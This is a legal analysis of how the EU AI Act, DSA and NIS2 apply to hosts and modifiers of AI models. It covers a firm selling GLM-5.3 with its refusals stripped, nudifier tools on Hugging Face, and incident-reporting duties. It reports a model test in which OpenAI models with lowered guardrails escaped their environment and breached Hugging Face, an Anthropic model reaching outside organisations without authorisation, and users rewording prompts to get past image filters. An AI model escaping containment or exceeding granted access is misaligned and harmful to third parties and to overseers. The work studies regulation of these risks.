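The Commission calls its test for modifiers indicative, which leaves room for exceptions. It uses another indicative test, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and there it expressly allows exceptions in both directions, depending on whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission states no such exceptions for modifiers, but it does say that every case needs its own assessment.

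The Commission also borrows an idea from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. Under that guide, a product may count as new after important changes meant to modify its "original performance, purpose or type". Abliteration AI sells its model for work that other models refuse, which looks like a change of purpose.

The removal of refusals is hard to fit under any of the three criteria. The model's generality hasn't changed, since it performs the same range of tasks as before, and the company says its capabilities haven't changed much either. Vonk reports that Anthropic's altered version refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, but did no worse on science questions. Refusal training affects which requests a model answers, not how well it could answer them. This distinction fits the Act, which treats capabilities as something to measure with benchmarks.

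That leaves systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. As long as GLM-5.3 does not count as having such capabilities, it poses no systemic risk in the legal sense, so removing its refusals cannot significantly change that risk. The Commission's explanation of the one-third test discusses changes in systemic risk only for models already classified as posing it.

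If the Commission designated GLM-5.3, the argument would be available, but Abliteration AI could answer it with paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, under which a model with safeguards "still poses systemic risks" and stays in the category. The company could argue that if adding safeguards does not reduce the risk for this purpose, removing them does not increase it.

The Commission could reply that paragraph 40 only determines which models need supervision. Once a model is in that category, Article 55 requires its provider to reduce the risk, which makes sense only if safeguards can reduce it. That seems the better reading, but a company that stayed hundreds or thousands of times below a published threshold would still have good grounds to challenge a fine. The Commission would have a stronger case if it revised the Guidelines first, and it has said that its approach to modifiers may change as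 the technology and the market evolve.

So the principle can override the test in law, but for GLM-5.3 in its present status it probably doesn't.

If Abliteration AI became the provider of an ordinary model, it would not have to restore any refusals. Its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document how it found and removed the refusal mechanism, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used, perhaps just a collection of prompts. Because it does not release the altered weights, it could not use the open-source exemption and would also need a representative in the EU.

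The consequences would be much more serious if Abliteration AI altered a model designated as having systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the altered version of such a model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company would have to notify the Commission and reduce the systemic risks. Because it runs the model itself, it could do this with filters, identity checks and monitoring, but it currently avoids most of these. Regular customers do not have to verify their identity, and *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* reports that the company considers such checks a poor way to distinguish legitimate use from abuse.

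If Abliteration AI offers its service in the EU, it has a lighter set of duties whether or not it counts as a modifier. It sells a browser chat and an API under its own name, so it is probably the provider of an AI system, for the same reasons as IONOS. If so, it must tell people that they are dealing with AI and mark the output as artificially generated. It seems to expect European customers, since it promises to answer requests under the EU's data protection law. Judging by Orrevan's price list, it also seems to reach some of them through resellers.

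### The position of the server company

Suppose Abliteration AI moved the stripped GLM-5.3 to servers rented from a company in Frankfurt. The server company would supply processors, storage and a network connection. It would not be the model's provider, because it would not have developed the model and would not offer it to anyone or put its name on it.

The Commission lists cloud computing services among the ways to place a model on the market. But in this case Abliteration AI supplies the model through the cloud, and the server company only rents out the servers.

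The server company is not a deployer either, because Abliteration AI decides how to use the system. The company would not become a modifier even if its customer removed the model's refusals on the company's machines. In a footnote on fine-tuning, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model, and the customer has that control on a rented server.

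The server company therefore has no duty under the AI Act to refuse the customer, report it or add controls, even if it knows what the customer sells. If Abliteration AI were found to have broken its duties as a provider, that finding alone would not transfer those duties to the server company.

The DSA is more relevant. Its preamble lists cloud computing as an example of a hosting service, and the weights are information that a customer has asked the server company to store. The liability exemption therefore fits rented infrastructure much better than it fits a catalogue that a cloud company chose itself. Under the preamble, a cloud company also does not become an online platform merely by providing the infrastructure for somebody else's website or application, so the server company does not have the additional duties of platforms, such as running an internal complaints system. It must still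 handle notices, give reasons and report certain crimes, as Hugging Face must.

A complaint about a single user should normally go to Abliteration AI first. Under the DSA's preamble, people should direct requests to whichever company has the technical ability to act against the specific illegal item, to avoid cutting off lawful material. Abliteration AI can close one user's account or block one type of request, while the server company may only be able to switch off the whole service, including for the banks and security testers that use it.

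If Abliteration AI rents American servers from an American company, the DSA may not govern that contract, because the DSA applies to services offered to customers in the EU. Wright reports that no US federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has called it "alarming" that US technology is helping people develop and operate such models.

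### How the server company could come to know

The Frankfurt company would learn very little from inside its own data centre. It would see a customer renting at least ten expensive processors and keeping them busy, as almost any company that runs a large model does. The DSA does not let authorities impose a general duty to investigate further. Any knowledge will probably come from one of four sources.

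**Abliteration AI's advertising.** Abliteration AI's home page advertises "unrestricted AI". A cloud provider's sales representative who read it would know that the model lacks refusals, but would not know of anything illegal. The *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* page shows sample requests for an "authorized engagement" and for a company's own red team, and a request for help harassing a colleague, which a customer's policy blocks. Such a page counts in the company's favour under section 202c of the German Criminal Code, where an outwardly visible criminal purpose is decisive. That would change if the page offered help with breaking into strangers' accounts.

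In a test reported by TechCrunch, the model answered a journalist with code for stealing passwords. A server company that read the report would have stronger evidence of what the model can do than an advertisement provides, because the journalist had tried the product. But the test does not identify an illegal item on the server or a crime by a customer.

A victim of an attack usually traces it to an internet address and sends an abuse report to the company that operates that address. The address is unlikely to belong to Abliteration AI's server, because the model returns text or code through an API and the attacker then runs the code elsewhere, perhaps on another cloud company's machine. The model's host may therefore never hear of the attack.

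If the victim traced the code to Abliteration AI, there might be little evidence left to prove it. On its *Zero Retention* page, the company says it processes prompts in memory and never writes them to disk or its logs. It says it records error codes and timestamps but not content. According to its *Trust Center* page, it typically keeps billing records for seven years. The police could therefore probably find out who paid for the service but not what that person asked the model.

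If the police find the evidence on the attacker's own computer and send it to the server company, the company then knows of a specific illegal activity by one of its customer's users. The weights are no more illegal than before. The sensible response is to pass the information to Abliteration AI and insist that it close the user's account. If Abliteration AI refused, or if such reports kept arriving without effect, the server company would find it much harder to argue that it was storing material for a lawful business.

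The effect of a regulator's letter depends mainly on what it contains. A server company that receives a request for information learns that an authority has suspicions, but this is not knowledge that a model is illegal. A reasoned decision that the service or the altered model breaks a particular law is much stronger, because the authority has already done the legal analysis that the company could otherwise say it was unable to do. After such a decision, the company should probably disable access promptly if it wants to keep the exemption.

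An authority can also issue an order under national or EU law, and the dispute is then no longer about what the host knew. Articles 9 and 10 of the DSA set conditions for orders to act against specific illegal content and orders to hand over information about a specific customer. The host must tell the authority without undue delay what it has done in response.

### What the contract lets it do

The server company can act before it has knowledge in the DSA's sense. Cloud contracts commonly forbid customers from breaking the law or attacking other people's computers, and many hold a customer responsible for what its own users do. They usually allow the cloud company to investigate a suspected breach and suspend the account. A company that doesn't want to host unconstrained models can also prohibit them in its terms.

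The server company then has to apply those terms diligently and objectively, as the DSA requires of any host. In Germany either party can end a continuing contract for good cause, but if the cause is a breach, the other party normally gets a warning and a chance to fix it. A server company whose terms forbid only illegal use would therefore take a legal risk if it cut off Abliteration AI overnight just because its model refuses so little.

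A less drastic option is to make safeguards a condition of the contract. The server company cannot easily place a filter between the model and its users, but Abliteration AI can, and it already has the software. Its Policy Gateway, which is currently optional, checks each request against rules that a business customer has written, then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates it. A server company could require a basic set of rules for every user, or identity checks for offensive security work. Abliteration AI might accept these terms if moving a model this large to another host were expensive enough.

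Cutting off a seller can have some effect, because the altered weights stay on its servers and its customers cannot keep a copy. This does not work when weights are openly published, because, as AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns, people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that no one can monitor. Even for a seller that keeps the weights, the effect may be limited, because other companies also sell stripped versions of GLM-5.3. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers several of them under a single name and can switch automatically to another provider when one is unavailable. A customer who bought access through such a router might not notice if the Frankfurt company closed Abliteration AI's account.

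## Nudification tools: a use the Act itself bans

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU bans outright. Since 2 December 2026, it has covered AI systems, often called nudifiers, that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the new rules, a system can be unlawful because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A host that read about GLM-5.3 or Abliteration AI, by contrast, learned of something dangerous but not clearly forbidden by EU law.

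### Sexual image tools on Hugging Face

Transformer's June 2026 investigation, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found tools on the platform for making fake nude images of senior American politicians, including sitting members of Congress. One user offered more than a dozen tools aimed at people in and around politics. Each was a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a file that adjusts an existing image model to produce a particular subject, in this case a real person's likeness. The file names showed that the LoRAs were meant for BigLust, a model used mainly to generate pornography.

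Hugging Face's content policy is clearer on nudification than on cyberattacks, because it forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent". Transformer sent the company all the links it had found and had received no reply by publication.

The company had known of such tools for about a year. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025 that users had moved the models to Hugging Face from Civitai, another model-sharing site, which had banned such models under pressure from payment processors. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (July 2025), Hugging Face removed some of the models the journalists reported, but left others up and did not ban the most active uploaders. Most of those uploaders still had accounts in June 2026, though some or all of their content was gone.

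*Unmoderated by Design*, a July 2026 audit by AI Forensics, examined Spaces, small web applications that users publish on Hugging Face and that run on its servers. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that seven of the nine top image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% had any moderation. AI Forensics relied partly on a language model to judge the results and does not present the audit as a legal assessment.

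However, it was a mainstream chatbot that moved legislators. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and within days users were making sexualised images of real women and girls. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* cites an AI Forensics estimate of at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a ban in May. Grok was not built to undress people, so a ban limited to purpose-built nudification tools would not have covered the case that caused the outrage.

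### What the ban covers

The text published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 adds two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It does not apply if the person has freely and explicitly consented to that particular use. It also does not cover cartoons, nudes of people who cannot be identified, or edits that only brighten or caption an existing intimate picture.

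Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 directive defines it. Consent is irrelevant, and the child need not be identifiable or real. The only exception is for activities that national law permits, such as police investigations.

The ban on intimate material does not cover models that produce only text, including code, such as GLM-5.3 and its abliterated versions. The ban on child abuse material very probably does not cover them either, because the directive's definition centres on visual depictions and live performances.

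A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000 under the Act, which may not deter it if it is profitable.

National authorities enforce the ban together with the AI Office. In Germany, the responsible authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Anyone can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*).

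### When a missing safeguard breaks the law

Article 5(1a) limits the ban on supplying these systems to two cases. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. In the second, the system has some other purpose, but all of the following are true:

- its design, training, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
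- users can get that outcome without significant technical modification
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it, and to correct misuse that has been observed or reported

The ban on sexual images covers systems that merely lack reasonable safeguards. For these systems, the missing safeguard is an element of the offence, so an authority must establish it before fining the provider of a general image generator. The Act's rules for models require risk reduction only where there is systemic risk, whereas the ban applies to a system of any size, including one built on a model too small to count as general-purpose.

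Filters alone do not exempt a system from the ban if its purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people. According to the preamble, the provider of such a system should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

Many of the safeguards that the preamble lists stop working once the developer publishes the weights:

| Measure | In published weights | On a managed endpoint |
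|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Works, though later training can undo it | Depends on the developer |
| Refusal training | Works until somebody removes it | Depends mainly on the developer |
| Prompt guardrails and content filters | Only if the user chooses to run them | The host can make them compulsory |
| Usage restrictions | Only as licence terms | The host can suspend accounts |
| Abuse detection | Not possible on the user's own machine | The host can monitor requests and images |
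| Notice and action | A repository can delete the file, but not copies | The host can block a user or a function |

Nobody has to adopt the whole list. According to the preamble, measures must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is milder than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the outcome. A provider whose good filter occasionally lets an image through will rely on the preamble, and probably should succeed, since no filter is perfect and the article itself refers to "reasonable" measures.

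Neither text gives a failure rate. Suppose an image editor refuses to undress a woman when asked outright, but usually complies if the user calls the picture a medical illustration. Rewording a request is not a technical modification, and it is easy to foresee, so this editor would very likely break the ban. Köver notes that users can also get around the blocks OpenAI and Google put on such prompts. These companies could answer that their filters are the state of the art, but they would still have to fix the workarounds people report to them.

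Published weights are harder to deal with. The civil-society group AlgorithmWatch had warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, and the condition about significant technical modification partly addresses that concern. As Köver reads the rules, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the modified system. That person could not use the one-third compute test to avoid responsibility, because the test applies to general-purpose models, not systems.

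It is unclear whether adding a LoRA counts as a significant technical modification. The file changes what the model can produce, but in common image programs a user only has to select it. If adding it does not count, the developer of the base model has to guard against it. Counting it as significant seems more workable for published weights, because the developer cannot block a file that someone else creates later. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

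### Who the ban binds

Article 5 prohibits three acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own. The provider usually performs the first two acts, though importers also place systems on the market.

"Placing on the market" covers only the first supply in the EU, so Article 5's list of banned acts does not include later supply by a distributor. A shop that passes on a nudifier that someone else has already placed on the EU market therefore does not itself seem to break Article 5.

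The ban on use applies only to a deployer who uses the system to make the prohibited material, so a design agency may still use a badly safeguarded image generator for its posters. Someone acting for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so criminal law, rather than the ban, has to deal with a private person who makes a fake nude of a neighbour.

A similar gap exists for uploaders, because "placing on the market" also requires a commercial activity. A person who sells access to a nudifier or earns money from advertising clearly meets this condition, but an anonymous hobbyist who uploads LoRAs for free may not.

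### How it applies to hosts

When a repository holds only a LoRA's weights, Hugging Face does not place an AI system on the market, because it did not make the file and a LoRA is not a system without a base model and software to run both. The amended Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still names AI systems and general-purpose models separately, and the new points in Article 5 mention only systems.

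On the other hand, the preamble mentions open-source releases when it discusses corrective measures, and refusal training and data cleaning are done to a model, so legislators evidently had published models in mind. But they may have meant models packaged with an interface, and a ban with fines this high should not extend far beyond its wording. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in October that the Omnibus rules "should also cover" the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they did not consider the matter settled.

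Spaces are easier to classify. A Space that accepts a photograph and returns a nude has an interface and a working model, so it is an AI system. Its provider is the user who developed it, if that user acts commercially. Hugging Face remains a host and has no duty under Article 5 to add a filter to someone else's application.

The ban bears most directly on a host that offers a managed endpoint. If IONOS is right that it is the provider of its AI Model Hub, it must make sure that the Hub, which produces images as well as text, does not generate the prohibited images. It may count safeguards that the developer trained into the model towards this duty, but if those are weak, it must add its own or withdraw the image model. Blaming the developer's model card would not help, because Article 5 applies to the system as supplied.

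Reports of misuse also matter for this host under the AI Act, because a provider that ignores them lacks one of the safeguards the article requires, a way of correcting "observed or reported misuse". As an example of a safeguard, the preamble suggests that providers which keep control of a system could follow up and report cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law. This suggestion does not create a separate duty to notify the AI Office.

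Given the size of the fines, a cloud company would be rash to rely on the argument that its endpoint supplies only a model and that the ban therefore binds the customers who build applications on it.

If a customer runs a nudifier on a rented server, the customer is the provider, not the server company. The company neither places the system on the market nor uses it, so Article 5 does not oblige it to inspect the server, install a filter or report the customer. If the customer effectively keeps EU users out, the system may not be on the EU market, though criminal law would still apply to child sexual abuse material.

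### How the ban changes a host's position under the DSA

A repository or server company that falls outside Article 5 can still lose its liability exemption under the DSA if it knows of illegal content and does not act. For an abliterated language model, the difficulty was finding a law that the model broke, but a notice about a nudifier can cite Article 5(1)(ba). Offering a banned system in the EU is unlawful, which makes the related information illegal content.

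How easily a host can recognise the illegality depends on which case applies. If a Space's page advertises that it undresses women from photographs and asks for no proof of consent, its purpose is plain, and a notice linking to the page should be enough. A general image editor takes more work to assess, but staff could test it on a photograph of a consenting colleague. If the editor complies with the first plain request and has no moderation at all, the host has little left to examine. If it has a filter that sometimes fails, the host would have to judge what the state of the art requires, which may well take more legal analysis than hosts must do under the DSA.

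Staff should not run the same test for child sexual abuse material. The preamble accepts that testing a system's compliance can be legitimate, but only where national law provides a defence. A host that does not clearly have such a defence should disable the tool and leave the testing to the authorities.

The political LoRAs are a borderline case under Article 5. A LoRA is not a system, so the article does not prohibit the file itself, and the person who downloads it may be a private user outside the ban. But each file's name identifies both the person shown and the pornographic model it goes with, which makes its purpose much clearer than that of most abliterated models. National criminal law or data protection law may also apply. Hugging Face does not need to settle these questions before acting, because its own policy already forbids the material and the DSA requires it to apply that policy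 diligently.

A server company that receives a valid notice about a nudifier site will usually have to suspend the service or make the customer stop offering it. But Köver explains that if the customer runs a general chatbot, the ban covers only the part of the system that generates the prohibited content, so the customer can switch off image editing and keep the rest.

Shultz and colleagues note that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removing the images, while new American and British rules require platforms to do so within 48 hours. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Most of the harm, they write, occurs on small and often offshore sites, but the DSA's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. They want hosts, app stores, payment companies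 and domain registrars to have their own due-diligence duties.

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifier apps from spreading. It did not ask Hugging Face.

### When a host must go to the police

Article 18 of the DSA requires a host to report some suspected crimes on its own initiative. If the host becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot identify that state, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol.

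Suspicion is a lower threshold than the actual knowledge that ends the liability exemption. The information can come from any source, including a press report or the host's own checks, but the article does not require the host to look for it. Deleting the material does not fulfil the duty.

The DSA's preamble gives child sexual abuse offences as an example of the crimes covered by its reporting duty. A provider that finds a customer using its managed endpoint to generate abuse images of a child therefore has to report it. A repository should do the same if an uploader offers a model for making sexual images of a particular child. In 2025 Transformer found a video model on Hugging Face that referred to an actress at the age of 15. If an uploader presented such a model as a tool for making sexual videos of her at that age, the platform would have good reason to call the police as well as delete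 the file.

The duty to report intimate images of adults is less certain. The Omnibus describes them in its preamble as sexual violence and a severe risk to health and safety, which supports reporting them. But Article 18 requires a suspected crime, and national laws on fake nudes still differ. Directive (EU) 2024/1385 requires every member state to criminalise making and sharing them where serious harm is likely, but states have until June 2027 to comply. A host that sees a user threaten to publish a fake nude unless the woman it depicts meets him should report the threat now. Article 18 does not require a report from a host that knows only that an image generator has no filter, even if Article 5 bans the generator.

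## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: who must report, and whom the AI Office can order

The DSA requires hosts to report some suspected crimes to the police. The AI Act separately requires the developers of the most powerful models, not hosts, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty attracted wide attention in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

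### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with lower guardrails for the test. The models left the test environment and got into Hugging Face and one other service while trying to solve the test tasks. OpenAI says parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure were compromised between 11 and 13 July.

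Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it disclosed the breach on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face said then that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no sign of tampering with public models or Spaces. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

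OpenAI also informed the AI Office. An earlier Euractiv report, linked in its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, describes this as a notification under the AI Act.

Hugging Face is a host, but in this case it was the victim. OpenAI provided the models and had lowered their safeguards, so only OpenAI could have a duty to report under the AI Act.

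### The duty to report a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, and must cover possible corrective measures. The provider or its EU representative files it through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The Commission has also published a template. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

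Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it results, even indirectly, in one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

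The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has broadly criticized. The definition also refers to systems, though Article 55 applies to models. It fits better with Article 73, which places a parallel duty on providers of high-risk systems. The Commission issued the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) on that duty.

The Code puts numbers on "without undue delay". Its signatories promise a first report within these periods:

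| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time to report starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

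The Hugging Face breach fits the Code much better than the Act, because the Code lists cybersecurity breaches and Article 3(49) does not. Nobody died, and the disruption does not seem to have been irreversible, so under the Act alone the AI Office would have had to argue that exposing the data infringed fundamental rights, or that the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious harm to property. Both arguments are possible, but neither is obvious. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if it first connected its models with the breach on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report.

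### Why a future incident may not be reportable

The lawyers Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the July breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The text of the Act gives at least two reasons why future incidents might not be reportable.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its provider places it on the market. OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.6 Sol by the time of the test. If only the unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not yet apply to it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats whether the Act covers models that escape from a test as an open question.

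The Commission could respond with several arguments. Recital 115 calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, which suggests that legislators had laboratories in mind too. Article 2(8) also does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, though the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data outside the laboratory, and an escape is not deliberate. A better argument is that the Guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. An unreleased version built on a released model could therefore already be subject to the duty, while an entirely new model would not be.

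The other ground is the harm that Article 3(49) requires. If a model gets into another company's network and somebody stops it after it has read a few files, the intrusion may not be a serious incident under the Act. The Code would probably still call for a report, but only from signatories.

### A known weakness is not yet an incident

Article 3(49) requires that something went wrong and led to harm. Ease of misuse alone does not meet that condition, however well documented it is, so nobody had to file an incident report when Anthropic published bypass rates for GLM-5.3. If the model had systemic risk, Z.ai would have to address the weakness under its separate duty to reduce risk.

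Suppose criminals use GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital's computers and patients die. Z.ai would have to report this serious harm only if GLM-5.3 counts as a model with systemic risk, which is doubtful. The case for a report is weaker still if the criminals use Abliteration AI's version. Abliteration AI is probably not a provider of the model, and Z.ai could say that somebody else had altered the model involved.

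Z.ai might also never hear of the attack, because it cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. A cloud that runs the model on a managed endpoint may have the relevant logs, but Article 55 does not require it to share them. It can still write to the developer, and if the developer has signed the Code, that message could start the time limit, since it may be how the developer learns that its model was involved.

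### What a host must report about itself

A host does have to report significant attacks on its own systems under the NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors. The directive applies through national legislation and covers cloud computing and data-centre companies, generally those of medium size or larger. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the company's services, severe financial loss for the company or considerable damage to others.

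The company must then send its national authority or incident response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification. The early warning must mention any suspicion of an unlawful or malicious act but need not identify the attacker. A company in Hugging Face's position in mid-July could therefore have reported under NIS2 several days before anyone knew that an OpenAI model was responsible. If an intruder reaches personal data, data protection law may require a separate report, also within 72 hours.

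Whether NIS2 covers Hugging Face depends on the service. Its paid endpoints and Spaces, which run on its servers, look like cloud computing. It is less clear whether a plain file repository counts.

NIS2 protects the host's own network, so a host usually has nothing it must report when a customer uses a hosted model to attack a bank, because the host's services keep running normally. However, Article 30 lets companies covered by the directive voluntarily report cyber threats and near misses. This may be the most useful channel for a cloud provider that finds customers preparing attacks with an unconstrained model, because the people who receive the report handle cyberattacks professionally.

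### Complaints and alerts to the AI Office

The operator of a managed endpoint may also complain about the model's developer under Article 89(2) if it counts as a downstream provider. The European Commission opened a channel for this on 31 July 2026, and its page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out the conditions. The company fills in a form, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and gives reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. It cannot complain anonymously.

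The complaint has to allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55. A cloud provider could complain that a model's developer has published no summary of its training data. It could complain that weak safeguards let the model answer harmful requests only if the model has systemic risk.

Companies that do not qualify have fewer options. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), anyone may use a general complaint tool, but it covers complaints about providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. A repository could use it to complain about a developer's chatbot, but not about the weights of the model behind it. People who work with providers can also use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and they might include an engineer at a cloud company that helps a developer run its model.

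The scientific panel offers a less formal way to reach the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel may base an alert partly on information it gathered on its own initiative, so nothing prevents a host from sending it information. The European Commission has appointed 60 experts to the panel, and they held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss, among other things, models escaping control. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs at least a simple majority of the panel's members. That is 31 votes if all the seats are filled.

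An alert does not require evidence that anyone has broken the law. A host could also supply figures that the developer lacks, such as the model's number of business users in the EU, which counts towards designation. Z.ai cannot count the companies that use GLM-5.3 through other clouds, but each of those clouds can pass on its own total without naming customers.

### What the Commission can demand from a provider

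The Commission exercises its powers over models through the AI Office. They come in four articles:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documentation and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance, or the scientific panel makes a justified request |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or to source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
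| Article 93 | Request compliance or risk reduction, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Where necessary and appropriate; risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For an intentional or negligent breach, including refusal of any of the requests above |

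Measures under Article 93 are formally requests, but they are orders in practice because a provider can be fined for not complying. The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue, though the fine must be proportionate.

The AI Office can do much of an evaluation of an open-weight model without asking anyone, because it can download the files. It could also buy access from a cloud as an ordinary customer. It needs the provider's help mainly for information that is not public, such as the training compute.

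All four articles are about the model's provider. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to make a host hand over its logs or customer numbers.

### The first requests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Even so, it sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", three weeks after those powers took effect. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

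On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), by the software company Unless, differs slightly, saying that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training data, and that the safety questions were a separate exercise.

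In October, it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their summer incidents. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. Speaking in Dublin that month, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

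There is no public sign that any company received a request as a host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so they could have received one as providers. A request to a developer may still affect hosts. A developer that has to explain how it monitors the use of its model will need information from the cloud companies that sell it, and may start to require that information in its contracts. The developer of an open-weight model often has no such contract with hosts.

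Regnier also said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Whether it has the staff to do this often is less certain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030.

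### Does an order against the developer bind the clouds?

Suppose the Commission designates GLM-5.3 as a model with systemic risk, evaluates it and orders Z.ai to withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission has this power even though Z.ai is Chinese, because it applies wherever the provider has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Z.ai could close its API to European customers and delete the weights from its Hugging Face page. Meanwhile, a cloud company in Frankfurt has its own copy of the weights and is selling access to them.

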